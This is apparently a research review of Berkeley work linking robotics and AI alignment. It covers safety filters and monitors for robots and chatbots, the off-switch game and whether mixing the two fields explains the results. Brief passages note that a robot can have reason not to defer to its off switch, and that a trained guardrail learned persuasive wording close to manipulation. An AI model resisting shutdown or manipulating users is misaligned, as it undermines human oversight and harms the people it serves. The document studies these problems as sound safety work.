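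Several of these researchers kept working on how robots learn what people want. Bajcsy and Fisac also argued that people working on AI safety should borrow from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep aircraft, power grids and other machines within safe limits.

### Stepping in before failure is unavoidable

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac distinguished a person's values from her needs. Values go into the objective that a system optimizes, while needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are constraints that it must always satisfy. An assistance game puts everything the person cares about into one reward, so enough convenience can outweigh a small risk of injury, a trade that a constraint would rule out.

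Checking a constraint only at the present moment is not enough. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second toward stopped traffic 100 meters ahead. It can brake at 6 meters per second squared, so it needs 75 meters to stop. If it brakes now, it will stop 25 meters short of the traffic. If it holds its speed for one more second, it will be 70 meters away and still need 75. At that point it won't have hit anything, but it will no longer be able to avoid a crash.

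Control theorists express this with a safety value V, which is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. In the example, V is 25 if the car brakes now and −5 if it waits a second.

A safety filter uses this value to supervise another controller. A monitor checks whether the system could still avoid failure after taking the controller's proposed action. If it could, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy designed only for safety. A car that always followed the fallback policy would be safe but might never move, so the filter uses that policy only when necessary.

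Fisac had worked on calculations of this kind with the Berkeley control theorist Claire Tomlin and others by 2015, a year before CHAI opened. This part of his training came from control engineering, not from the center.

### A filter for conversations

To extend the filter to chatbots, Bajcsy and Fisac replaced the car's position and speed with the chatbot's internal state, the numbers that encode the conversation so far. The chatbot's actions are what it says. In their example, a child asks for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no harm by itself, but the child might choose a metal one and put it in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

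What happens next depends on the child as well as the chatbot, so they defined V as the result of a game:

V(z) = max over AI policies of [ min over human policies of ( min over time of ℓ(z) ) ]

Here ℓ measures the distance from failure and is negative once a failure has happened. The AI system chooses the policy that keeps ℓ as high as possible, while an imaginary adversary chooses the worst human behavior from a set the designers allow. A conversation can stay safe if V is at least zero.

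The noisily rational formula assigns each human action a probability. The filter checks only whether an action is in the allowed set, so a 1% chance that the child picks a metal bowl counts as much as a 50% chance. Designers have to choose that set, but they don't have to estimate how reliable people are. If the set contains everything a person could physically do, the chatbot could hardly recommend a kitchen knife. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers might exclude reckless acts by people who know the consequences. The guarantee would then not cover anyone who acts that way.

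The system also needs to know what counts as a failure. They list four sources of this knowledge: rules that designers write down, common sense that a model picked up in training, direct feedback from a user about something like an allergy, and needs the system infers from a person's behavior. For the last, they cite work by Shah, Dragan and others on inferring preferences from the state of a room.

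### What the filter's theorem leaves open

In their main theorem, Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if a system starts in a state its monitor considers safe, then with the filter in place it never enters the failure set, whatever the underlying AI model proposes and whatever the person does within the allowed set. This is because every action that passes the filter leaves the fallback policy able to keep the system safe, so a safe action is always available at the next step.

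The main difficulty is meeting the theorem's conditions. The monitor has to predict correctly whether the fallback policy will succeed, perhaps many exchanges later. In addition, the failure set contains only the states that the AI system recognizes as possible failures. Bajcsy and Fisac mention a chatbot that makes a racist remark and can't detect the effect on the user. The theorem could hold for that chatbot even if it kept hurting people.

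They didn't build a filter for this paper, but they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an AI assistant told a user, whose parents were out, to make popcorn in a covered bowl. They asked whether the user might have come to harm, and GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns only one part of the filter. GPT-4 also judged a finished conversation, whereas a monitor has to predict the danger before the assistant replies.

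They expected that, for the foreseeable future, such filters would offer only statistical assurances, which leave room for rare disasters. They also warned that someone could use the same methods to build a system that plans a conversation many steps ahead to manipulate the user.

### A robot arm and a bag of Skittles

Bajcsy's group first tried the idea on robots. Engineers usually write a robot's safety constraint as a distance between objects, which works for collisions but not for spilling or tearing. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead used a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into an internal, or latent, state and predicts how each action will change it. They used labeled images to train a classifier to recognize failures in the latent state, then computed V by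 reinforcement learning on futures predicted by the world model.

They began with a simulated car, for which they could calculate the correct answer exactly. Of 250 starting points from which a perfect controller could avoid an obstacle, the filter that worked from images succeeded from 240, and one that knew the car's exact position succeeded from 246. When they trained the world model on data without right turns, the filter wrongly classified states as hopeless if only a right turn would avoid the obstacle.

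In the next simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with an existing method, which estimates each action's risk of failure and blocks the action if that risk is above a chosen threshold.

| Controller, over 50 runs | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
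|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Existing method, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Existing method, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The new filter prevented nearly half of the failures without stopping the arm from doing its task. It still let the arm knock over a block in one run out of five, far short of the theoretical guarantee.

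Finally, they had a real arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from recordings of 1,000 random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled candy. To create a controller that needed supervision, they trained one to imitate people lifting the bag by its closed end, and sealed the opening during those demonstrations so that nothing could fall out. The controller had the same weakness as Alice's reward function in the lava example.

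Without the filter, this controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in one run without the filter and did the same with it, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

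The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colors. It failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, though with one of them it stepped in too late. Nakamura and colleagues think the system recognized the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags but couldn't predict how they would move. They acknowledge that the method has no formal assurance because there can be errors in the world model, the classifier and the computed V.

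Later papers address these weaknesses separately. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the world model's predictions with what the robot observes, and becomes more cautious when they disagree. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the latent state preserves, and a world model can predict well while discarding information that matters for safety. Bobu had met the same problem with missing features. Making a filter more cautious doesn't help with dangers the robot can't represent.

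Others have made it easier to specify what the filter should avoid. Nakamura's filter needs retraining for each new constraint, but *AnySafe* (2025) lets people specify one with an image while the robot is running. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates constraints stated in words, for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

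### Guardrails that recover

Bajcsy and Fisac returned to language models as joint advisers of *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025). Guardrails for language models usually label unsafe outputs and refuse to carry them out. Refusing doesn't help if the model is steering a car toward an obstacle, because doing nothing also leads to a crash. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, with one billion parameters, to foresee failures and choose actions that avoid them. It learned from simulated outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

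In one test, models steered a simulated car using only a written description of the scene. The trained guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller that had access to the exact state of the simulation. GPT-5 reached it safely in 39.5%, but it ran with minimal reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would do with more time to think.

The guardrail was worse at detecting danger. It flagged in advance only 56% of the actions from which it later failed to recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimated its ability to recover. This violates the 2024 theorem's most important condition, that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will work.

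In a second test, a shopping agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the same small model without the training succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training, but eight carts are too few to show which method works best.

The third test was closest to the original proposal, because the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. It received the correct steering action and had to persuade the driver to take it. Its advice raised the share of safe trips from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to warnings that seemed urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and in one example the guardrail stressed the danger and put the safe action in capital letters.

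The guardrail had therefore learned to adapt its wording to whatever persuaded the listener. That is useful for preventing a crash, but it is also close to the manipulation that Bajcsy and Fisac had warned about. With a different goal, the same training could teach a model to pressure people into buying something.

These experiments test a simpler filter than the one proposed in 2024. Pandya and colleagues' equations leave out the adversary who picks the worst human response, so the guardrail is designed around one simulated driver's habits. The researchers also say that the method needs a simulator that can reliably determine whether an outcome was safe, which many uses of AI agents lack. For example, nobody can measure whether a conversation has damaged someone's mental health as readily as they can check a shopping cart's total.

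### Learning from every kind of physical feedback

Losey continued the research on physical corrections that he had begun with Bajcsy and Dragan. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey wanted a person to be able to guide a robot arm through a task, push it when it went wrong and rank its attempts in one session. Jeon, Milli and Dragan had already combined such feedback, but their robot needed a list of relevant features. Mehta and Losey trained neural networks to learn the reward without such a list.

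Rankings are already comparisons, and their method turns demonstrations and corrections into comparisons too. When a person guides the arm along a path, the computer generates slightly distorted copies and trains three networks in parallel to score her path above them. It also trains them to score a correction above both the motion it replaced and distorted copies of the correction. The training uses the same two-option formula as RLHF. The robot can also ask her to compare two motions about which the networks disagree.

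The method assumes that people's demonstrations are nearly optimal. If someone's hand shakes, some of the distorted copies may be better than the path they demonstrated, and the robot will learn to prefer the shaking.

Fifteen people tested the method on a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks. Each person taught the arm with this method and three existing ones, giving six pieces of feedback each time. When the task was to keep the arm away from the person, the new method had lower regret than all three. On the other two tasks, it did significantly better than two of them but not significantly better than the third, a simple method that imitates the person. Participants rated the new method the best learner. They also preferred it to the same two methods, though Mehta and Losey note that those two took over 15 minutes, compared with about 10 for the others.

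Mehta and Losey then compared their method with Bobu's method for missing features, in which a person first demonstrates the feature. Simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks. When both methods had all the features they needed, Bobu's had lower regret on two tasks and they tied on the third. When a feature was missing, Mehta and Losey's method did better on all three, even though Bobu's received ten extra demonstrations of that feature. A complete list of features from the designer therefore saves the robot a good deal of learning, but an incomplete list can make it learn less well.

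Bobu and Sadigh have both used language models to supply some of what a robot's designers leave out. In 2025, Bobu and three colleagues developed Masked IRL, in which a language model helps a robot choose among the reward functions that fit a demonstration. Sadigh, whose earlier work had people compare driving maneuvers, co-wrote a 2023 paper on designing rewards with language models. *Robometer* (2026) cites both papers and uses comparisons to train general-purpose reward models for robots.

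### Ties to alignment research

Bajcsy teaches ideas that Russell's group developed for alignment to students who came to learn about interactive robots. In her Carnegie Mellon lecture on human feedback, she lists proxy rewards and the off switch with physical corrections. She cites *Inverse Reward Design* and *The Off-Switch Game* alongside her own paper on corrections, and refers students to Dragan's Berkeley course notes for part of the mathematics. She presents the off switch as a source of information about what people want, as Jeon's framework does, and leaves out the original worry that a machine might disable it.

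Funders have supported Bajcsy's work as both AI safety and robotics. *Andrea Bajcsy*, her Schmidt Sciences profile, lists her under the AI Safety Science program, which a later version calls Science of Trustworthy AI. In May 2025 she also won a five-year National Science Foundation grant for robot safety in places such as homes and hospitals (Lindahl, 2025). Her profile at the CMU Robotics Institute lists among her aims both aligning AI models with users' values and preventing robots from tearing, spilling or breaking things.

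Some of these researchers also take part in current alignment research. Pandya and colleagues presented their guardrails at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and cite the 2025 paper on AGI safety that Shah and Dragan co-wrote. Bajcsy and Fisac cite Russell, Christiano and the critique of RLHF by Casper and colleagues. Fisac worked with Lazarski on whether pragmatic robots are easier to correct, and Bobu worked with Hadfield-Menell on assistants that track changing goals. Losey's work is less closely connected to alignment. He and Mehta build on Jeon's framework but present their method as a way to teach robot arms in places such as factories.

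It is harder to tell whether these laboratories send students into alignment. Bajcsy's Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon lists four doctoral students, and she finished her own doctorate only in 2022, so few of her students have had time to graduate and choose a career. A student at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute can do research on language-model safety without changing departments, as Pandya did in working on the guardrails.

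## What the cases share, and whether working together explains them

The people who left Berkeley took very different jobs, but their research there shared one idea. In all five projects, a person has a reward that the machine can't observe, and the machine treats something she does as evidence about that reward.

| Project | Who raised the question | What alignment contributed | What robotics contributed | Tests | Later use |
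|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games (2016) | Russell, following earlier models of assistance | The worry about fixed objectives | Abbeel's result on feature totals, and an analogy with legible motion | Simulations at first, 16 people in Minecraft in 2025 | AssistanceZero, and assistants that track changing goals |
| Off-switch game (2016) | Omohundro, Soares and Russell | The question and the model | Nothing traceable | None with people or robots | Theory of machines that accept correction |
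| Inverse reward design (2017) | Hadfield-Menell's group, building on Singh | The inference from a written reward | The chore of tuning rewards, a simulated arm, and human studies in 2018 | Simulations in 2017, people in 2018 | Easier reward design for robots, little use in language models |
| Physical corrections (2017) | Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan | Little in 2017, more in the 2018 work on missing features | The arm, its controller and the method of bending a path | Ten people with a real arm | Robots that notice missing features or combine several kinds of feedback |
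| Common model of feedback (2020) | Jeon, Milli and Dragan | The off switch and the written reward as kinds of feedback | Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections | Simulations | Teaching methods for robot arms |

The projects differ most in how much they draw on each field. The off-switch game is nearly all theory, the corrections study is nearly all robotics, and inverse reward design began as theory and moved toward robotics within a year.

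Experiments with people came mainly from projects that Dragan's laboratory led. Russell co-wrote the original papers on assistance games, the off switch and inverse reward design, none of which had human participants. In a progress report six years after the first of these papers, CHAI (2022) still described its work with real people as "first forays" into assistance games.

### What the dates rule out

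Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell posted the CIRL paper on 9 June 2016, according to a footnote by Founders Pledge. Berkeley announced the center 81 days later, so the center can't have started their collaboration. It probably had little to do with their off-switch game paper either. They posted it on 24 November, less than three months after the launch, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. The center didn't hold its first annual workshop until May 2017 or appoint its first research scientist until March 2018.

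The collaboration may have shaped the center, rather than the reverse. Open Philanthropy began discussing a new center with Russell in concrete terms in 2016, and he did not plan to announce one without substantial new funding. That spring he was already teaching a course with Dragan. He may have recruited her and Abbeel as co-investigators partly because they already worked together.

The center's funding and courses could still have helped keep the collaboration going. The dates are also consistent with joint supervision as an explanation, since it began before the center opened and needed only professors willing to share a student.

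But even joint supervision did not introduce the two fields to each other, because inverse reinforcement learning had already passed from Russell through Ng to Abbeel by 2004. The record therefore shows what happened when two neighboring fields worked together. It is much weaker evidence about fields that are further apart, such as robotics and moral philosophy.

### The same few people

Dragan co-wrote all five of the original papers, and Russell, Abbeel and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the first three, so the five projects are closer to one long line of research than to five independent results. Their use of the same model is therefore weaker evidence that combining robotics and alignment leads researchers to that model than it would be if five separate groups had arrived at it.

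Dragan's own interests could explain much of that line of research, since her work on legible motion already dealt with hidden goals three years before CHAI opened. If so, she would have studied hidden objectives wherever she worked, and Russell's presence mainly affected which examples she chose.

Taste is hard to separate from the arrangement, because such an arrangement consists largely of hiring people with overlapping interests and letting them share students. It would help to know what the same supervisors produced in other combinations. Founders Pledge counted three of the center's papers among the best-received work on AI safety in machine learning, because a leading conference had accepted them. One was a 2018 paper by Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Russell on machines that act for several people at once. None of its authors was a roboticist, and Critch's doctorate was in mathematics.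 Conference acceptance is a low standard, but Russell also met it when working without roboticists.

### Groups that lacked the mix

Another way to test the claim is to look at groups that worked on similar problems with only one of the two kinds of researcher.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on shutdown without roboticists and got no further than making a machine indifferent to its off switch. The Berkeley group gave the machine an incentive not to disable the switch. That solution came from decision theory and from Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about their objectives, so the comparison favors his proposal more than it favors robotics. Researchers without robotics training were also good at finding weaknesses in the Berkeley answer, as Carey did with his sign-error example and MIRI did in its essay on fully updated deference.

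MIRI is also a poor control group because the two organizations shared a researcher. Critch was on leave from MIRI when he helped launch CHAI, and he continued to advise MIRI after joining the center.

Ashesh Jain and colleagues at Cornell provide a better comparison for the corrections study. Starting in 2013, they had a person slightly improve a robot's proposed path, sometimes by moving the arm. The robot then changed its weights according to the difference in features between the two paths. Bajcsy and colleagues used nearly the same rule in 2017. Two of CHAI's founding collaborators were at Cornell, but Jain's work began three years before the center existed.

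So a robotics group could find the rule without alignment theorists. The Berkeley group added a model of the person's hidden objective and applied the rule while the robot was still moving, but robotics research on shared control already used the idea of a hidden goal. The comparison with Cornell is strong evidence that the 2017 corrections paper didn't need a mixed group. It is less informative about the later work on missing features, which drew on alignment papers.

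The industry labs are the hardest comparison to interpret. A team from OpenAI and DeepMind published the method that grew into RLHF, which has been used far more in practice than anything in the table. The team didn't need a center that combined human-robot interaction with alignment. But it tested the method on simulated robots, using an algorithm that Abbeel had helped develop, and CHAI lists Abbeel as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. The companies also had more engineers and computing power than a university group. Their success shows that a differently organized team can produce an influential method, but not which arrangement does more with the same resources.

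### Laboratories that had to move

None of these comparisons holds everything else equal. Some studies of other scientists come closer, because the scientists didn't choose whom they would meet.

One such study, Catalini's *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018), tested whether proximity causes scientists to work together. It used the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris, which from 1997 forced laboratories to relocate, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. The data covered 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building and separated 248 pairs. Catalini compared each pair with itself before and after a move, so lasting differences in how well pairs get on don't affect the comparison.

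In an average year, 0.4% of all pairs published together. Moving into the same building raised a pair's chance of doing so by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini reports as an increase of 3.5 times. The increase did not appear until at least two years after a move. Pairs that had moved apart did not collaborate significantly less, although they gradually began to cite different literature.

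CHAI and the rest of the Berkeley AI Research Lab had well under a year in their new building before the pandemic. If collaborations there had developed as slowly as in Paris, the move could not have led to any of the five projects.

Catalini also found a larger increase for pairs of laboratories that worked on dissimilar topics than for pairs that worked on similar ones, but the difference could easily be chance. The estimated increase was 1.8 percentage points for pairs with dissimilar keywords and 0.6 for pairs with similar ones, with standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.3 points.

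Pairs that came to share a building were also 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, and they seemed to produce more papers in the bottom quarter too. Catalini attributes this to working together taking less effort at close range, which lets scientists put more into good ideas and also try weak ones. While the moves were under way, though, laboratories did a smaller share of their campus collaborations with other laboratories, probably because their new neighbors suited them less than the ones they would have chosen.

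### Ninety minutes at Harvard

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomized who met whom. In early 2012, Harvard offered up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, and applicants had to send someone to one of three evening events. The 402 participants included imaging specialists and clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned them to rooms of about 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes looking at one another's posters.

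Of the pairs in the same room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, about 75% more than the 0.16% of pairs in different rooms. That is a large effect for one evening, but only 52 pairs applied together, 19 of them from the same room. About 11 of those 19 would have been expected to apply together anyway, so the meetings created roughly eight new partnerships. In the simplest analysis, the effect is significant only at the 10% level.

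Boudreau and colleagues found that meeting helped most when two people worked in the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs shared a clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. Their counts also imply that meeting made no difference to people in different areas, who applied together about 0.14% of the time whether or not they met. This seems to conflict with Catalini's finding about dissimilar laboratories, and neither study has enough cases to settle the matter.

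Much as at Berkeley, some people in the Harvard data knew a technique and others knew a problem. Pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician made up nine of the 19 same-room partnerships and 16 of the 33 others. Their chance of applying together rose from about 0.16% to 0.27% when they shared a room, much the same as for everyone else. A difference in skills didn't seem to prevent a partnership, while a shared medical problem appeared to help. At Berkeley, Russell and Dragan had different skills but shared the problem of inferring goals from behavior, so they resemble the pairs for whom meeting was most useful.

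Both studies show that contact can cause collaboration. They can't show that it did at Berkeley, where people chose their colleagues. The Harvard experiment also measured grant applications rather than research results.

What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter that reviews research on innovation, concludes that proximity matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and less for continuing one. That conclusion rests partly on Catalini's study, so the review does not independently confirm the study.

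### What combining fields costs

In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a 2015 draft of a later journal article, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied almost 900 scientists at American research centers and about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article by the range of fields it cited, giving more weight to rare combinations. An article that drew on chemical engineering and anthropology would score higher than one that drew on chemical and civil engineering.

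They compared a scientist at the 80th percentile of this score with one at the 20th. The more interdisciplinary scientist published 24 articles instead of 26 and received 297 citations instead of 253. That gain leaves out the citations lost by writing fewer articles, and including them makes the overall effect on citations slightly negative. Citations to interdisciplinary scientists' articles also varied more widely, with more articles cited heavily and more cited very little.

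The loss of output seems to occur while people plan and carry out the research. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, attributed it mainly to the difficulty of learning another field and communicating with people from it. Peer review seemed to contribute less, since in a sample of 711 articles from two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review.

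Several of the detailed findings suggest that the Berkeley researchers lost less output than average. Output fell only when scientists combined dissimilar fields, and robotics and alignment already shared much of their mathematics. The drop was also smaller for people who worked repeatedly with the same collaborators, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell did.

A study by Leahey and colleagues also supports the argument from timing. It compared the articles scientists published in the five years before they became affiliated with a center with those they published in the five years after. Affiliation neither increased the benefits of interdisciplinary work nor reduced its drawbacks. Most scientists at these centers worked with industry in established fields, so the result may not carry over to a center trying to found a new field.

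The study followed scientists over time but did not assign anyone to interdisciplinary work. Comparing each scientist with herself removes the effect of lasting differences in ability, but not of circumstances that change, such as a new grant that both widens her interests and slows her down.

It also concerns research across fields rather than training in more than one. Leahey and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which academics who worked outside the field of their doctorate reported significantly fewer publications than those who had stayed in it. On training itself, Leahey's *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research* summarizes interviews with 18 scholars whom the Mellon Foundation had funded to study a second field after tenure. The scholars found the work harder and slower, and said that it reduced their output. Because they had all taken the training, the interviews can't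 show how they would have done without it. They were also established scholars, whereas Berkeley's doctoral students learned both subjects at the start of their careers and had less to unlearn.

### Counting the students

The careers of people trained at Berkeley could in principle be more direct evidence of whether working together explains what the cases share. At least ten people who worked with Dragan there as students, postdocs or visitors now have prominent posts in alignment or robotics. How impressive that is depends on how many others had the same training and did something else.

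Founders Pledge reported that CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21, but dividing ten by that number would give a meaningless rate. The ten include students from other years and Losey, a visitor from Rice, while the 25 to 30 include students who never worked with a roboticist. Counting the names on the center's website wouldn't help either, because CHAI lists former staff, such as a director of partnerships, among its alumni. A proper count would include every student who entered CHAI or Dragan's laboratory in a given period, with anyone who belonged to both counted once, and would record who supervised them and what they were doing ten years later.

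The missing figure could change the conclusion. Suppose a center has trained 30 students and nine are now well known, six of them cross-trained and three not. Cross-trained people outnumber the others two to one on a list of successes. But if 20 of the 30 students were cross-trained, the success rate is 30% in both groups, six of 20 with cross-training and three of ten without it.

Published accounts of the center's alumni tend to favor the most successful ones. Founders Pledge said that alumni had done very well and listed Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind among the places they went. CHAI's (2021) announcement of five departures shows a more ordinary mix. Hadfield-Menell went to MIT and Karthika Mohan, a postdoctoral scholar, to Oregon State University, both as assistant professors. Thanard Kurutach became a research engineer at Cruise, a self-driving car company. Of two research engineers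 at the center, Steven Wang started a master's degree at ETH Zurich and Cody Wild joined Google Research. These are good outcomes, but only some would make a list of famous alumni, and people who left research are less likely to appear in any announcement.

Some alumni also did well in alignment by another route. Adam Gleave came to Berkeley from a machine learning group at Cambridge, worked on how to specify and compare reward functions, and founded the research organization FAR.AI.

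Even a complete count would not rule out selection, because students and supervisors at Berkeley chose each other. If cross-trained students did better than the rest, part of the difference would have existed when they arrived.

### How others judged the center

Outside assessments of CHAI are mostly favorable but rarely address its mix of fields. Open Philanthropy did not give the mix as a reason for its first grant, which it renewed in 2021.

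Founders Pledge recommended the center to donors for its research, its training of new researchers and its influence on policy. It considered the center's academic standing especially valuable because AI safety was controversial. It described the center's research as spanning "computer science, psychology, economics and other areas", without mentioning robotics.

Founders Pledge did not provide an independent second opinion. It relied on research and expertise from current and former Open Philanthropy staff, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to it. It also overstated one result by crediting the center with a proof that CIRL leads to provably beneficial systems that necessarily defer to people. The theorems are narrower, since a robot in the off-switch game can have good reason not to defer.

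The center's own reports are more specific about the research but no more independent. CHAI wrote in 2022 that the game with one person and one robot had produced many important insights, and that serving many people at once raised further difficulties. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, called the center "a vibrant interdisciplinary research hub". None of these assessors compared the center with a similar one without roboticists, so their approval is evidence that CHAI did good work, but not that its mix of researchers was the reason.

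### Would a division of labor have done as well?

A skeptic could accept that both fields contributed and still doubt that anyone needed training in both. Alignment theorists could have written the theory and roboticists could have built and tested the machines, with each group reading the other's papers. The Berkeley group itself often worked this way. It took a key step in solving CIRL from the control theory work of Nayyar, who was not a co-author. The OpenAI and DeepMind team also took its formula for human choices from statisticians and psychologists of the 1950s.

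Leahey and colleagues found that scientists who wrote separate papers in several fields published more than others, and that only those who combined distant fields within the same paper published less. This fits the skeptic's case well. If it holds for alignment, a theorist who sometimes writes a robotics paper might publish just as much, while one who tries to combine both fields in every paper would publish less.

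The reply is that people read only what they have a reason to look for. At Harvard, every participant received a booklet with the posters and contact details of everyone who attended on any of the three nights, and could search an online database of colleagues' publications. People who had met in the same room were still more likely to apply together, so the written information did not fully replace meeting.

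Inverse reward design is a Berkeley example because Hadfield-Menell and Dragan tested it on human designers within a year. Another robotics group could have read the paper and run the same study, but would first have had to realize that a paper about robots and lava could help with tuning a robot arm.

This reply supports contact more than it supports years of joint training. In Paris, laboratories that had been neighbors kept collaborating after they moved apart. Losey likewise kept publishing with Dragan's group for years after his short visit. A shared course, a long visit or a joint project might therefore provide much of the benefit while letting most students specialize.

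Joint training is a more plausible explanation when the useful step is noticing that two problems are the same, as with the missing features that misled both Milli's simulated robots and Bobu's real arm. But Dragan had worked on both projects, so one supervisor who knew both fields may have been enough.
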